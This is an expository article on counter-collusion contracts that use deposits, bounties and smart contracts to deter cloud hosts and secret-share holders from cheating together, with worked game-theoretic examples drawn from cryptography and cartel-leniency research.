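# Counter-collusion contracts: paying a participant to report a collusion attempt

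## Why separate hosts may collude and what a counter-collusion contract does

A counter-collusion contract makes it unprofitable for several hosts to cheat their common client together. A host is a firm or server that computes or keeps a secret for someone else, and the client is whoever hires the hosts. Each host pays the client a deposit in advance. The client keeps the deposit of any host that turns out to have cheated, and promises forgiveness and a reward to the first host that reports a plan to cheat. Computer scientists proposed such contracts for cloud computing, and later work applied them to secrets that several servers keep jointly.

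### The same task on two clouds

A company that cannot repeat a long calculation in-house can send it to two cloud providers and compare their answers. It accepts the answers if they match and investigates if they differ, since at least one must then be wrong. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2017) studies this arrangement. Two providers that agree on the same wrong answer will pass the comparison. They have a reason to do this, since each collects the full fee without spending anything on the work.

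The comparison works only for tasks with a single right answer, so if a task involves chance, the client has to give both hosts the same random seed. The right answer must also be hard to guess, or a host could skip the work and still match an honest host's answer.

### A secret split into shares

The second case involves no calculation at all. A client wants to store a secret without trusting any one host with it. In a t-out-of-n secret-sharing scheme the client turns the secret into n pieces, called shares, and gives one to each host. Any t shares rebuild the secret, and any smaller number give no information about it. The number t is the threshold. (Authors count differently. In *Silent Guardians* (2026), a protocol for running decision trees on two servers, t is the largest group that learns nothing, so rebuilding takes t + 1.)

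For a threshold of two, the client draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number, picks the slope at random, and gives each host one point on the line. One point is compatible with every possible secret, so it takes two points to determine the line and the secret. Higher thresholds use curves that need more points.

*Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Gong, Kate and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cryptocurrency wallet whose owner splits her signing key among many servers. A threshold number of servers must endorse each payment, but the same number can also make a payment she never ordered or rebuild the key.

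Everything here depends on the non-collusion assumption that fewer than t hosts will pool what they hold. Designers usually justify it on commercial and legal grounds. *P²RAG* (2026), a two-server design for private document search, repeats a list that Microsoft researchers drew up in 2011: collusion may be physically infeasible, too costly, illegal, or against the hosts' business interests, and outsiders who break into two systems separately may be unable to coordinate. *MORSE* (2024), another two-server design, argues that rivalry also discourages collusion. A cloud provider that gives its share to a competitor also gives it evidence of the leak, and the competitor can then invoke privacy law against the provider and take its customers.

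That last argument is weaker than it looks. *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) describes a hypothetical buyer who publicly offers each server $100 for the output of a function applied to its share. The function removes anything that could identify the server. A struggling host reasons that the output would prove nothing in court, because the client made the shares and could have produced it herself. If nobody else sells, the buyer learns nothing and the sale does no harm. If many others sell, the host would rather not miss out on $100. It therefore sells, and the other hosts may do the same.

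### A wrong answer can be checked, a leak often cannot

Two clouds that collude can return a false result, but anyone willing to pay for the computation can run it again and see who lied. When share-holders collude to break secrecy, there is nothing to recompute, because the client's files are intact and every later answer is right. Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) similarly note that other parties can detect and punish active misbehaviour, while leakage is often impossible to detect. A system can protect correctness against collusion without protecting secrecy. In *Silent Guardians*, the servers cannot alter an output unnoticed even if all of them collude, yet privacy still depends on their not doing so. Dong and colleagues address only correctness.

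The gain from colluding also differs. A cloud that skips a task saves at most what the task would have cost, which the client can estimate. To keep the estimate simple, Dong and colleagues assume that no outsider pays for a wrong answer; if one did, the deposit would have to rise. Hosts that keep a secret collude to sell it to an outsider, so their gain is whatever the outsider will pay, and the client may have no idea how much that is.

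One leaked key can also expose many rounds of data, which raises the penalty needed to deter a sale. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When One Leak Pays Forever*, model a committee that jointly holds a decryption key and could sell it. If 100 rounds of data are each worth 1 to the buyer, a penalty of 1 deters the sale only when every round has its own key. When one key opens all the rounds, the penalty must be 100, and if investigators can trace only one leak in ten, it must be 1,000. The model assumes that a sale becomes public, which favours the client. As the chance of tracing a secret sale falls towards zero, the fine needed to deter it grows without limit.

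### Payoffs, equilibria and reasoning backwards

The argument for counter-collusion contracts uses game theory. A payoff is what an outcome is worth to a player, measured here in money after costs. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can increase its payoff by changing only its own strategy.

The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. The police hold two suspects in separate rooms. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If one confesses and the other does not, the first goes free and the second serves ten years. If both confess, each serves five. Whatever the other does, a suspect serves less time by confessing (none instead of one year, or five instead of ten). So both confess and serve five years each, although they would have served only one each if both had stayed silent. Both confessing is the only Nash equilibrium. A client would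 like to put its hosts in the same position, with collusion in place of silence.

However, hosts decide in sequence rather than simultaneously. One host, the ringleader, proposes collusion, and the other, the follower, then chooses how to respond. To analyse a game in stages, one starts at the end and works backwards, asking at each point what the player whose turn it is would actually do. This rules out equilibria that rest on empty threats. For example, a client might threaten to recheck every answer at ruinous cost. Hosts that believed the threat would behave, but when the time came, the client would not carry it out.

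In an invented example, each host earns a fee of 3 for a task that costs 1 to compute. A host caught cheating loses a deposit of 5, and a follower that reports the plot ends up with 4 after the client forgives and rewards it.

| What happens | Ringleader | Follower | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion, both compute | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Both cheat, nobody reports | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Both cheat, the follower reports | −5 | 4 | −1 |

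The follower moves last. If it receives a proposal, it can refuse (payoff 2), collude quietly (3) or collude and report (4), so it reports. The ringleader can predict this, and makes no proposal because it would get −5 by proposing and 2 by not proposing. The client pays no reward, because there is nothing to report. Dong and colleagues set two of the client's contracts against a secret one that binds the hosts to the same wrong answer. They prove a similar result for two clouds, showing that if the deposits are large enough, the only equilibrium is for neither cloud to propose collusion and both to compute honestly.

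The argument would fail if the hosts could sign their own agreement fining the follower more than 1 for reporting, because quiet collusion would again be the follower's best choice. Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues point out in *Breaking Omertà* (2025) that colluders have the same contractual tools as the client, and often the advantage of moving second.

### Who holds the money and who settles a dispute

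Deposits and rewards influence a host only if it believes the money will actually be taken or paid. Smart contracts provide that assurance. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Those computers run the program and agree on the outcome, and the program holds the money, so neither side can go back on the terms. Dong and colleagues ran their contracts on the Ethereum blockchain for less than a dollar each at 2017 prices. Because anyone can read the ledger, they recorded only cryptographic stand-ins for the inputs and results. Blockchain delays make the method unsuitable for urgent tasks.

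A program of this kind can establish that two submitted answers differ, but it cannot determine which is right. Dong and colleagues therefore rely on a third party, trusted by all sides, to recompute the task when there is a dispute. Its fee must exceed the price of two hosts, or the client would give it the work in the first place. A host that cheats pays the fee out of its deposit. If the hosts reason as they do in the model, this prospect is enough to deter cheating, and nobody ever calls the third party in.

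If a secret leaks, the third party has nothing to recompute, so the reporter needs a collusion proof. A collusion proof is evidence, which anyone can check, that someone rebuilt the secret without permission.

### Why not use more hosts, or stronger cryptography

Cost limits how many hosts a client can use. In 2017 Dong and colleagues priced three sizes of IT infrastructure with Amazon's own calculator and found that moving to the cloud saved between 50% and 69% over three years. A client could therefore pay for two cloud copies without spending more than it would on its own machines. The usual replication schemes need at least three copies, which would wipe out the saving for large clients. On their figures, the largest installation costs $18.8 million in-house, $18.7 million as two cloud copies and $28.1 million as three. Even two copies save less than 1% at that size, though for the smallest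 installation three copies would still have cost slightly less than owning the machines.

When hosts share a secret, adding hosts without raising the threshold creates more groups that could collude. Raising the threshold makes collusion harder, but it then takes fewer absent hosts to lock the client out. If the threshold equals the number of hosts, a single crash is enough.

Alternatively, one host can attach a cryptographic proof that it did the computation correctly. Dong and colleagues cited overheads of 10<sup>3</sup> to 10<sup>9</sup> times the cost of the task. Newcastle University's *Smart Counter-Collusion Contracts for Verifiable Cloud Computing (Prologue)* (2017), a blog post by one of the same researchers, gave a range of 10<sup>3</sup> to 10<sup>6</sup>. The post calculated that, at the low end, a small business using £500 of computing a month would need £500,000 worth of proofs.

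Those figures are old, and current overheads vary with the kind of program. Much of the recent work concerns AI models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports close to 15 minutes to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter language model over 2,048 tokens (word fragments). Proving one fine-tuning step takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times longer than the step itself. For much smaller models, one system proves 86 to 174 generated tokens a minute. Checking a finished proof takes little computation in all these cases. The slowdown is still far worse for general programs, which run hundreds of thousands to millions of times slower than normal on a proof-producing virtual machine, according to *ZK-Tracer* (2026).

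Some of the most pessimistic estimates of proving time are already out of date. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, which was calculated by multiplying the time for one pass by the number of tokens. Newer systems prove the whole sequence at once. Xia and colleagues also list a vendor's claim of 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on a single processor, though it comes from a blog post without peer review. If others reproduce that result, slow proofs will no longer be much of a reason to prefer two hosts and a deposit for that kind of work.

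Trusted hardware is faster, but the client then has to trust the chip maker. None of these methods solves the second case. A proof of correct computation does not stop a host from passing on its share, and no cipher can keep a secret from a group that the scheme itself allows to rebuild it. Here a client turns to incentives because cryptography cannot prevent the collusion, however much the client is willing to spend.

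### One owner, no one to betray

This analysis assumes that each host pursues its own interest before, during and after a collusion. Cryptographers traditionally divided participants into honest ones, which follow the rules, and malicious ones, which may do anything. Halpern and Teague, whose model *Pseudo-Equilibria* (2025) restates, introduced share-holders that are neither honest nor malicious but act in their own interest. Dong and colleagues argue that this fits cloud companies, which are more likely to cut corners for profit than to attack a customer for no reason, and which keep making their own decisions even when they conspire. Because of this assumption, the contract offers no assurance against a host willing to lose money to do harm.

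Kelkar and colleagues note that economists have modelled colluders either as a single entity that maximises joint profit or as individuals who continue to act separately. Counter-collusion contracts depend on the second model, because a single owner of both hosts would have no reason to report. As the last column of the table shows, the owner's total payoff is 4 for honesty, 6 for quiet collusion and −1 for collusion with a report. Reporting would earn one subsidiary a reward but cause the other a bigger loss, so the owner never reports, and the payments that kept two independent hosts honest don't stop it from cheating. The owner could still lose its deposit if someone outside discovered the fraud, but the client can't rely on a report from inside.

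Formal ownership is the clearest case, but an intruder who controls both hosts is in the same position as an owner, and so is a group whose members trust each other completely. Bormet and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own scheme, which guarantees evidence of a leak only if there is no large coalition of mutually trusting parties. Hosts under different brands may share a parent company, and hosts with chips from different manufacturers may share an operator. A smart contract takes in account numbers and deposits, which don't show who controls the hosts, so the client has to find that out before hiring any of them.

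## Setting the deposits and the reward for two hosts

In the invented example above, a follower that reported a plot ended up with 4, a number chosen only because it is larger than 3. A client drafting a real contract must find deposits and rewards that produce this ranking. Dong and colleagues do this with three contracts. The client and both hosts sign the Prisoner's contract, which deters collusion as long as the hosts cannot make binding promises to each other. The Colluder's contract is a secret agreement in which the hosts make such promises. To counter it, the client signs the Traitor's contract with the first host that reports.

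The same figures, in any currency, will serve for all three.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| w | pay to each host for a correct answer on time | 100 |
| c | a host's cost of computing the task | 80 |
| ch | the third party's fee for recomputing the task and settling a dispute | 250 |
| d | deposit each host pays under the client's contract | 350 |
| b | bribe from the ringleader to the follower | 40 |
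| t | deposit each colluder pays under the hosts' own contract | 450 |
| z | w − c + d − ch, the payoff of an honest host whose partner cheats | 120 |

### The Prisoner's contract

Each host pays its deposit by a first deadline and sends its answer by a second. The client pays in 450, enough to pay both hosts and the third party. If the answers match, each host gets its pay and its deposit back. If they differ, or only one arrives, the client must call the third party, which recomputes the task and identifies any host that sent a wrong answer or no answer.

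If the third party names one host as the cheater, that host's deposit of 350 covers the third party's fee of 250, and the honest host receives the remaining 100 as a bonus on top of its pay. The client gets the right answer and spends 100, the pay of one host. If both hosts cheated, the client keeps both deposits and pays the third party out of them. A third deadline protects the hosts against a client that stalls. If the client has neither paid nor complained by then, the contract pays every host that delivered.

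The table gives the payoff of one host, after computing costs.

| | The other host is honest | The other host sends the agreed wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| This host is honest | 20 | 120 |
| This host sends the agreed wrong answer | −350 | 100 |

If the other host is honest, honesty earns w − c = 20 and cheating loses the deposit. If the other host cheats, honesty earns z, while joining in earns w, because the matching answers pass the comparison and nobody has computed anything. The client therefore needs z > w. Writing out z and cancelling w on both sides gives the first condition:

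d > c + ch

In the example, the deposit d is 350, which exceeds c + ch = 330. The bonus, d − ch, must exceed c because the honest host has paid for a computation that its partner skipped. With a deposit of 300, the bonus would be 50 and betrayal would earn 70, less than the 100 each host could keep if they trusted each other and both cheated.

Above 330, honesty pays each host better whatever the other does. Dong and colleagues prove that mutual honesty is the only sequential equilibrium, a stricter form of Nash equilibrium in which every move must be the player's best, given its beliefs about the moves it cannot see. Newcastle University's *Smart Counter-Collusion Contracts for Verifiable Cloud Computing (1/2)* explains the result by considering a host that is invited to cheat. The host's best reply is to accept and then send the right answer, which earns it 120 if the ringleader goes through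 with the plan. A ringleader that knows this will not trust any host that accepts.

A reviewer asked whether it would be enough to make hosts sign their answers, so that the client could publish any answer that later proved wrong. Dong and colleagues replied that this could work if the hosts did not collude and if exposure hurt them enough. It fails against collusion because a client that cannot recompute the task cannot tell when two matching answers are wrong.

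### Earlier bounties and the missing ceiling

*Incentivizing Outsourced Computation* (Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues, 2008) had already proposed paying one contractor for catching another. The paper considers projects such as SETI@home, which sent radio telescope data to volunteers' home computers for analysis. Someone had released a modified version of the SETI@home software that did no computing and returned made-up results.

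Belenkiy and colleagues show that a client who gives one job to two contractors and compares their answers creates two equilibria, one in which both compute and one in which both cheat. A bounty of at least r/(1 − q) removes the second, where r is the pay and q is the chance that a shortcut produces the right answer. For a yes-or-no question q could be high, so the contractor must also return a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all the intermediate steps. That brings q close to zero, so with pay of 100 the bounty must be at least 100. Strictly, their proof requires a bounty of only 80, the computing cost, which is also the minimum in the Prisoner's contract. Using the pay instead is safe because contractors turn down jobs that pay less than they cost.

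Their theorem requires only that the fine be above zero and doesn't limit the bounty relative to the fine. With a fine of 10 and a bounty of 300, two allied contractors could agree that one will lie and the other will catch it. The liar loses 10 and the catcher earns 320, so the pair makes 310 on a job that would earn them 40 honestly, or 200 if both cheated unnoticed. The client also has to recompute the task to find out who lied. Belenkiy and colleagues analyse colluders that stage disagreements to burden the client with extra checks, but their calculation leaves out the bounty. Kupcu (2014), in *Incentivized Outsourced Computation Resistant to Malicious Contractors*, later considered contractors that set out to do harm.

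The same trick fails under the Prisoner's contract because the bonus comes out of the liar's deposit after the third party takes its fee. The pair would lose 230 overall (120 − 350 = −230).

### Whether to hire a second host at all

A client can also hire one host and recompute some of its answers at random. *Incentive Engineering for Outsourced Computation in the Face of Collusion* (Khouzani, Pham and Cid, 2014) compares this with hiring two hosts, for a client with limits on its budget, its capacity for checking, and the fine it can collect. The paper finds that, without bounties, a client should never hire two hosts that may collude. Two colluding hosts behave like one, so the client can drop the second, check the first just as often, and save a fee.

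Bounties can make the second host worthwhile again. When the two answers differ, the client checks some of the cases and pays a bounty, as large as its budget allows, to a host that was right. Khouzani and colleagues consider two rules for the unchecked cases: the client either fines both hosts or pays both. Under either rule, the client never pays the bounty if the scheme works, but the hosts must believe that it could. They prove that if the client pays both hosts in unchecked cases, two hosts are the better choice when the largest fine it can collect is less than the cost of a check minus the cost of computing, provided the client can afford enough checks to make its promise believable. In the example, this means a fine below 170.

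For large fines they reach the opposite conclusion, which applies to the Prisoner's contract. Suppose a single host is paid 100 and puts down a deposit of 350. If the third party recomputes a fraction p of the jobs, a cheat expects to earn 100 − 450p and an honest host earns 20, so honesty is more profitable when p is above 17.8%. At 18%, the client spends an average of 145 per job, compared with 200 for two hosts. A single host is cheaper whenever the deposit satisfies d > c + ch, because the checks cost about c × ch/(w + d) per job, which is then less than c and therefore less than a second host's pay.

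Two hosts are therefore not necessarily the cheapest option, but they suit a client whose third party cannot recompute a fifth of the client's work, or a client who cannot be relied on to keep paying for checks that never find anything. Comparing two answers costs almost nothing, and the third party in the Prisoner's contract works only if something goes wrong.

### The Colluder's contract

All these schemes wrongly assume that a host cannot bind itself to collude. But the hosts can use a smart contract, just as the client does. In the Colluder's contract, the two hosts agree on a wrong answer. The ringleader pays in a deposit plus a bribe (t + b = 490), and the follower pays in a deposit (t = 450). If both send the agreed answer, each gets its deposit back and the follower also gets the bribe. If only one does, it takes everything in the contract. If neither does, both get their money back.

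| What the hosts send to the client | Ringleader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both send the agreed wrong answer | 60 | 140 |
| Only the follower sends the right answer | 100 | −330 |
| Only the ringleader sends the right answer | −370 | 140 |
| Both send the right answer | 20 | 20 |

Betraying a cheat earned 120 under the Prisoner's contract alone, but it now costs the follower 330, because the bonus is less than the 450 it loses.

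The colluders have two conditions to meet. The ringleader must prefer w − b to the w − c that it would earn honestly, so b < c. It saves 80 by not computing and gives up 40 of that. The second condition sets t. A follower that keeps its word while the ringleader breaks it loses d to the client but collects t + b from the ringleader. Its best alternative is z, which it could earn by being honest while the ringleader sent some third answer that neither had agreed on. Keeping its word is better if t + b − d > z, or

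t > z + d − b

which is 430 in the example. This is more than the colluders strictly need. If each expects the other to keep the deal, a deposit just above 20 already makes it unprofitable to break it. The larger sum makes following the plan the best choice whatever the other host does, and so leaves collusion as the only equilibrium.

The client could offer a larger bonus, but the hosts could respond by raising t. They get t back when the plot succeeds, so raising it costs them only the temporary use of the money. Newcastle University's *Smart Counter-Collusion Contracts for Verifiable Cloud Computing (2/2)* describes this exchange as an endless loop.

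### The Traitor's contract

The client ends the loop by paying hosts to report the deal instead of paying them to break it. The Colluder's contract depends only on the answers that the hosts submit, so a follower can tell the client everything and still meet the contract's terms by submitting the agreed wrong answer.

Reporting alone would not help the follower. If it reported and sent the right answer, it would forfeit 450 to the ringleader. If it reported and sent the wrong one, the third party would find that both hosts had cheated, and the follower would lose its 350 to the client. The Traitor's contract solves this by letting the follower send the wrong answer under the Prisoner's contract, where the ringleader can check it, and the right answer under the Traitor's contract. The client then always calls in the third party, even though the two public answers match.

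To sign the contract, the client pays in w + 2d − ch = 550 and the reporter pays in 250, the third party's fee. If the third party finds that both hosts cheated, and the reporter's separate answer is right, the reporter gets back its 250 and receives the client's 550. The 550 covers its lost deposit (350), its normal pay (100) and the reward (100). The table shows what a follower earns if the ringleader sends the agreed answer.

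| Follower's conduct | Prisoner's contract | Colluder's contract | Traitor's contract | Computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent and sends the wrong answer | 100 | 40 | none | 0 | 140 |
| Reports and sends the right answer to both contracts | 200 | −450 | 0 | −80 | −330 |
| Reports and sends the wrong answer to both contracts | −350 | 40 | 0 | 0 | −310 |
| Reports, sends the wrong answer publicly and the right one separately | −350 | 40 | 550 | −80 | 160 |

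The follower does best by joining the plot and reporting it. The ringleader then loses its deposit and pays the follower the bribe, which leaves the ringleader with −390. It could get 20 by doing its job, so it doesn't propose a plot, and both hosts compute honestly.

If the ringleader suspects a report and sends the right answer after all, it ends up with −370, slightly better than −390, and the follower still gets 160. In their proof, Dong and colleagues rank these two outcomes the other way round. That is correct only if t exceeds z + d, here 470, which their stated condition does not guarantee. This error does not affect the theorem, because the ringleader still loses far more than it could gain.

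The follower's reason for reporting is much weaker than the ringleader's reason for fearing it. Reporting earns z + b and silence earns w + b, so the gain from reporting is

z − w = d − c − ch

or 20. The bribe cancels out, because the follower collects it either way. Legal advice, management time or the loss of a useful business partner could easily cost a company more than 20. The client can widen the margin by raising the deposit, and each extra unit of deposit adds a unit to the gain.

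Even a small chance of a report can deter the ringleader. Compared with honest work, it gains 40 if the follower stays silent and loses 410 if the follower reports, so proposing collusion has a negative expected payoff once the chance of a report exceeds 40/450, or about 9%. A minority of followers who report could therefore be enough to deter ringleaders, even if most followers would rather keep quiet.

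Dong and colleagues argue that another secret contract between the hosts would be pointless, because once the third party recomputes the task, a host's payoff depends only on whether it cheated. This holds for contracts whose payments depend only on the hosts' answers. A contract could instead fine a host for reporting, and the fine would need to be only a little more than 20. A later section discusses this problem.

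### The order of signing

A follower that wants to report has to do things in this order:

1. Wait until the ringleader has signed the Colluder's contract and paid in its 490.
2. Report to the client and sign the Traitor's contract, checking that the client's 550 is there.
3. Sign the Colluder's contract and pay in 450.
4. Send the wrong answer under the Prisoner's contract and the right one under the Traitor's contract, both before the deadline for answers.

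If the follower reports too early, the ringleader can still back out and do the work. The third party then finds no cheating, and the follower loses its 250 even though the report was true when the follower made it.

Signing the Colluder's contract too early is also dangerous for the follower, because the client signs a Traitor's contract only with the first host to report, and that could be the ringleader. A ringleader that reported its own plot would lose 350 and the bribe of 40, receive 550 and spend 80 on computing. It would end up with 80, more than it could earn from quiet collusion (60) or honest work (20), while the follower would end up with −310. The reward can therefore make it profitable for a host to invent a plot and lure a careless partner into it. A follower avoids this trap by trying to report before it signs, because the client turns it away if the ringleader has already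 reported, and it then knows not to sign.

The sequence also requires a lot of cash. By the third step the follower has paid in 350, 250 and 450, a total of 1,050 for a job that pays 100. If it stayed silent, it would tie up only 800. A ringleader would therefore benefit from choosing a partner that can afford to collude but not to report. A client could lend the reporter the extra 250 or take it out of the reporter's existing deposit, but a reporter whose claim proved false would then need to be able to repay it.

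### False reports, staged betrayals and the size of the reward

A reporter does not have to prove anything. It can give the client the address of the Colluder's contract and the agreed wrong answer, but the contracts settle based only on the third party's findings. Because this makes reporting easy, the client needs some protection against false reports of collusion.

The reporter's payment of ch discourages false reports. If both hosts did their work and one still reported a plot, the third party would find no cheating and the client would keep the payment of 250. The false reporter would end up with −230 instead of 20. It would profit only if the other host cheated independently, which that host has no reason to do without a Colluder's contract.

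Two hosts might also stage a real plot, have one of them report it, and share the reward. The reporter gets 160 and the ringleader loses 390, so together they lose 230, whereas honest work would earn them 40. In symbols, the pair's total is z − d, which simplifies to w − c − ch. The deposit d cancels out because the amount the ringleader forfeits returns to the pair through the reward, minus the third party's fee. Staging a betrayal therefore costs the pair that fee and one host's honest profit.

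As a general rule, the reward must stay below the fines it triggers. Otherwise, two hosts could take turns being caught and profit at the client's expense. Here the ringleader's fine is 350. The hosts would break even at a reward of 370, because they also give up an honest profit of 20, so the rule is slightly stricter than necessary. A reward below 80 would make silence more profitable than reporting, because a reporter has to compute the task and a silent colluder does not.

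Dong and colleagues set the reward at d − ch = 100, near the bottom of this range. This is the most the client can pay out of the ringleader's deposit after the third party takes its fee. Economists studying leniency for cartels have reached a similar formula. In *Divide et Impera*, Spagnolo concludes that the best scheme rewards the first party to report with the fines of all the others. *Optimal Leniency Programs* adds that where rewards are costly to finance, only the first reporter should receive one, equal to whatever is left of the others' fines.

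A client with some money of its own could offer a larger reward. With a reward of 300, the follower's gain from reporting rises from 20 to 220, and a staged betrayal still loses money (−30 for the pair, against 40). The client would have to pay in 750 instead of 550, and a reported plot would cost it 300 in all. If the contracts work, no plot occurs and the client gets its money back. But a ringleader that trapped a careless follower would make 280 instead of 80, so raising the reward makes it more important to decide whether a ringleader may claim it.

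### The 2017 test

Dong and colleagues tested the contracts on Ethereum in 2017, when one ether, the network's currency, cost $87.32. The Prisoner's contract cost $0.65 in fees without a dispute and $0.88 with one. The Colluder's contract cost $0.42 and the Traitor's contract $0.53. Most of the fees went to storing the programs. Storing the Prisoner's contract cost about $0.40, but a client that reset an old contract for its next job would pay about $0.01 instead.

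These prices are out of date. By the time Newcastle University published its post, ether had risen from about $90 to about $360. According to the post, fees would rise by less than that, because a change to Ethereum had made the necessary cryptography cheaper.

The model assumes that the currency keeps its value while the contracts run. A change in its value matters more for the deposits than for the fees. Suppose the hosts pay their deposits in ether, while electricity and the third party's services are priced in dollars. A deposit worth 350 exceeds c + ch by 20, so a 6% fall in the price of ether would leave it too small to satisfy d > c + ch. The client can demand a larger deposit or use a currency whose value moves with the dollar.

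### What each assumption costs

The contracts assume an honest client. Two honest hosts cost the client 200, but a plot that one of them reports costs it only 100, so the client gains from a reported plot. A dishonest client could ask a friendly host to propose a plot and then call in the third party against the other host. The other host's deposit of 350 would more than pay the fee of 250. The deadlines protect hosts only against a client that refuses to act. Dong and colleagues leave malicious clients to future work and note that handling them would require significant changes to the contracts. They also assume that the third party is honest, although a corrupt one could give away any honest host's deposit.

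The task must have a single right answer. Even with a shared random seed, two honest machines that round numbers differently would return different answers, and at least one host would then lose its deposit. The contracts also don't distinguish mistakes from fraud. An honest host that errs in a fraction e of its jobs earns 20 − 450e on average, excluding any bonus for the other host's errors, so it makes no profit at an error rate of 4.4%. A larger deposit deters fraud more strongly, but it also drives away honest but unreliable hosts.

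Outside money raises the required deposit by the same amount. If a competitor pays each host x once the client accepts a wrong answer, the first condition becomes d > c + ch + x. For x = 1,000, the client has to ask for a deposit of more than 1,330. The client must also know of the competitor or guess how much a wrong answer is worth to others. If it guesses too low, the follower doesn't report the collusion and the contracts don't protect the client.

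Deposits of this size are expensive to hold. At an interest rate of 6%, locking up 350 for a year costs 21, which is more than a host earns on the job. For a task that takes an hour the interest is negligible, but a company with many clients needs cash for all its deposits at once. Dong and colleagues suggest pooling deposits or insuring them. The insurance would have to exclude deposits lost through cheating, or it would remove the deterrent.

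The hosts in the model are risk neutral, so they care only about average payoffs. Dong and colleagues say that the client can adjust the deposits to suit hosts with other attitudes to risk, but caution makes a ringleader less willing to gamble on a follower's silence and also makes a follower less willing to report if it doubts that the client and the third party will do their part. A follower whose report goes wrong could end up with −390 instead of 160, because it has computed the task but never receives the client's 550. Silence is worth 140, so even a risk-neutral follower keeps quiet if it thinks the chance of failure is above 20/550, or 3.6%, and a cautious one keeps quiet at a lower chance.

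The least realistic assumption is probably that the hosts deal with each other only once. Large cloud companies meet repeatedly, and a host that reports today may lose a partner for later collusion. Suppose that chance decides which host proposes each time, and that a report ends all further collusion between them. Quiet collusion then earns each host an average of 100 per job, which is 80 more than honest work, while a report brings in an extra 20 only once. If neither host knows which job will be the last, staying silent earns more than reporting when the chance of another joint job exceeds 20%. With the larger reward of 300, the chance would have to exceed 73%.

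Belenkiy and colleagues deal with repetition by drawing new contractors at random for every job, so that a favour is hard to return. This works well for a project with thousands of volunteers. But a client with ten hosts can form only 45 pairs, and over several hundred jobs each pair would be drawn several times.

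## Extending the reward to more than two hosts

One report is enough to end a plot between two hosts, but in a larger group a single defector may be unable to stop the others, and several members may claim the same reward. Some hosts may also be malicious and ignore money. The client has to work out how many members must betray the group and what to pay each one.

### Paying the only player who reports

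In *Strengthening Nash Equilibria*, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2023) imagine three pirates with 300 coins. If they cooperate, each gets 100. One pirate cannot rob the other two, but two can rob the third and take 150 each. Now suppose a robber can betray his partner and take all 300 coins, but if both robbers betray each other, the third pirate gets everything. Each robber would rather have 300 than 150, so neither can rely on the other.

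They prove that a designer can add such options to any game with bounded payoffs and so protect any Nash equilibrium against coalitions of any size. When the equilibrium prescribes one action for each player, the new option is to report a deviation. If only one player reports a real deviation, that player gets more than the best payoff in the original game, and those who deviated get less than the worst. A player who reports falsely gets the same penalty, as do two players who report at once.

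Some protocols require players to choose at random, so no single action proves a deviation. In one example, each player picks 0 or 1 by tossing a coin, and wins if at least half the players picked the same number. Players who secretly agree on 1 win every time, though each choice could have come from a fair coin toss. The solution is to let players bet on each other's choices, at odds that are profitable only for someone with inside knowledge. If a correct bet pays 2 and a wrong one costs 3, an outsider loses 0.5 on average, while a colluder who knows what its partner will pick gains 2.

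The scheme still needs the designer to act as a trusted third party who observes the actions and imposes the penalties. The protection applies to coalitions of any size, but, like the two-host contracts, it fails if the members trust each other completely or have signed a contract that punishes betrayal.

### Two extractors among many participants

Private set intersection lets several organisations find the entries common to all their lists without revealing the rest. A bank might use it to check customers against its partners' records. The result always discloses something about each list, so Abadi (2023), in *Earn While You Reveal*, proposes that the buyer of the result pay the other participants.

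The scheme has two layers. In the first, participants pay deposits into a smart contract and compute the intersection. If dishonest participants learn the result and keep it from the others, the honest ones receive compensation from the deposits. In the second, the buyer also pays for each common entry, since a fixed price could be too high or too low for what the buyer learns. The price per entry is m × l + 2r, where m is the number of participants other than the buyer, l is the reward for each of them, and r is the fee for each of two "extractors" that recover the common entries. If m is 5, l is 2 and r is 1, the buyer pays 12 per entry.

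The extractors could collude over what they recover, so they pay deposits too. Abadi reuses the Prisoner's, Colluder's and Traitor's contracts to set them against each other. Like the third party in the original contracts, an auditor settles disputes for a fee, and the participants have to trust it.

The cryptography keeps the lists private even if most participants actively collude. The incentives are more fragile because they depend on two extractors, however many organisations take part. If one company controls both extractors, adding participants would not add anyone who might report collusion.

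### TRAP: joining a coalition in order to betray it

If a coalition makes two groups of a blockchain's computers accept different lists of payments, it can spend the same money twice. Attackers did this to Ethereum Classic in 2020 and double-spent $5.6 million. When messages can be delayed for an unknown time, ordinary protocols cannot guarantee agreement once a third of the participants are dishonest. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli (2021), in *TRAP*, tolerate larger coalitions if some of the members care about money. Their protocol works as follows:

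1. Every participant pays a deposit and votes on a value with signed messages. The result is provisional.
2. If a coalition makes two honest groups accept different values, its members must have signed contradictory messages. Anyone who collects these has proof of fraud.
3. Each participant broadcasts an encrypted message. It contains a fingerprint of the provisional value or, from a betrayer, the proof of fraud.
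4. Each participant broadcasts a list of the encrypted messages it has received. This establishes who committed to a report in time.
5. The participants release their decryption keys. If enough fingerprints match, the value becomes final. If proof of fraud appears, the participants choose one of the two values or merge them, draw one betrayer by lot and pay it a reward. All the other colluders they have identified lose their deposits.

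The encryption protects the betrayer. Without it, malicious members could threaten to copy any report they saw and compete for the reward.

For n participants, of whom k are rational and t malicious, the protocol needs

n > 3k/2 + 3t and n > 2(k + t)

Seven participants, two of them rational and one malicious, satisfy both conditions, since each right-hand side is 6. A value becomes final when five participants confirm it. The coalition can show one value to two of the four honest participants and another value to the other two. With the coalition's three votes, each side reaches five. If one rational member withholds its vote, each side has only four, so one betrayer is enough to stop the attack.

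Suppose that a successful attack earns 1,000, which the two rational members share. The formulas then require a deposit above 250 and a reward of twice the deposit. With a deposit of 260, a betrayer receives 520 instead of its 500 share of the loot. The other two colluders lose 260 each, which covers the reward exactly. (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli illustrate their bound with one rational and two malicious participants out of seven, but that case needs n > 7.5. They leave open whether the bound could be lower.)

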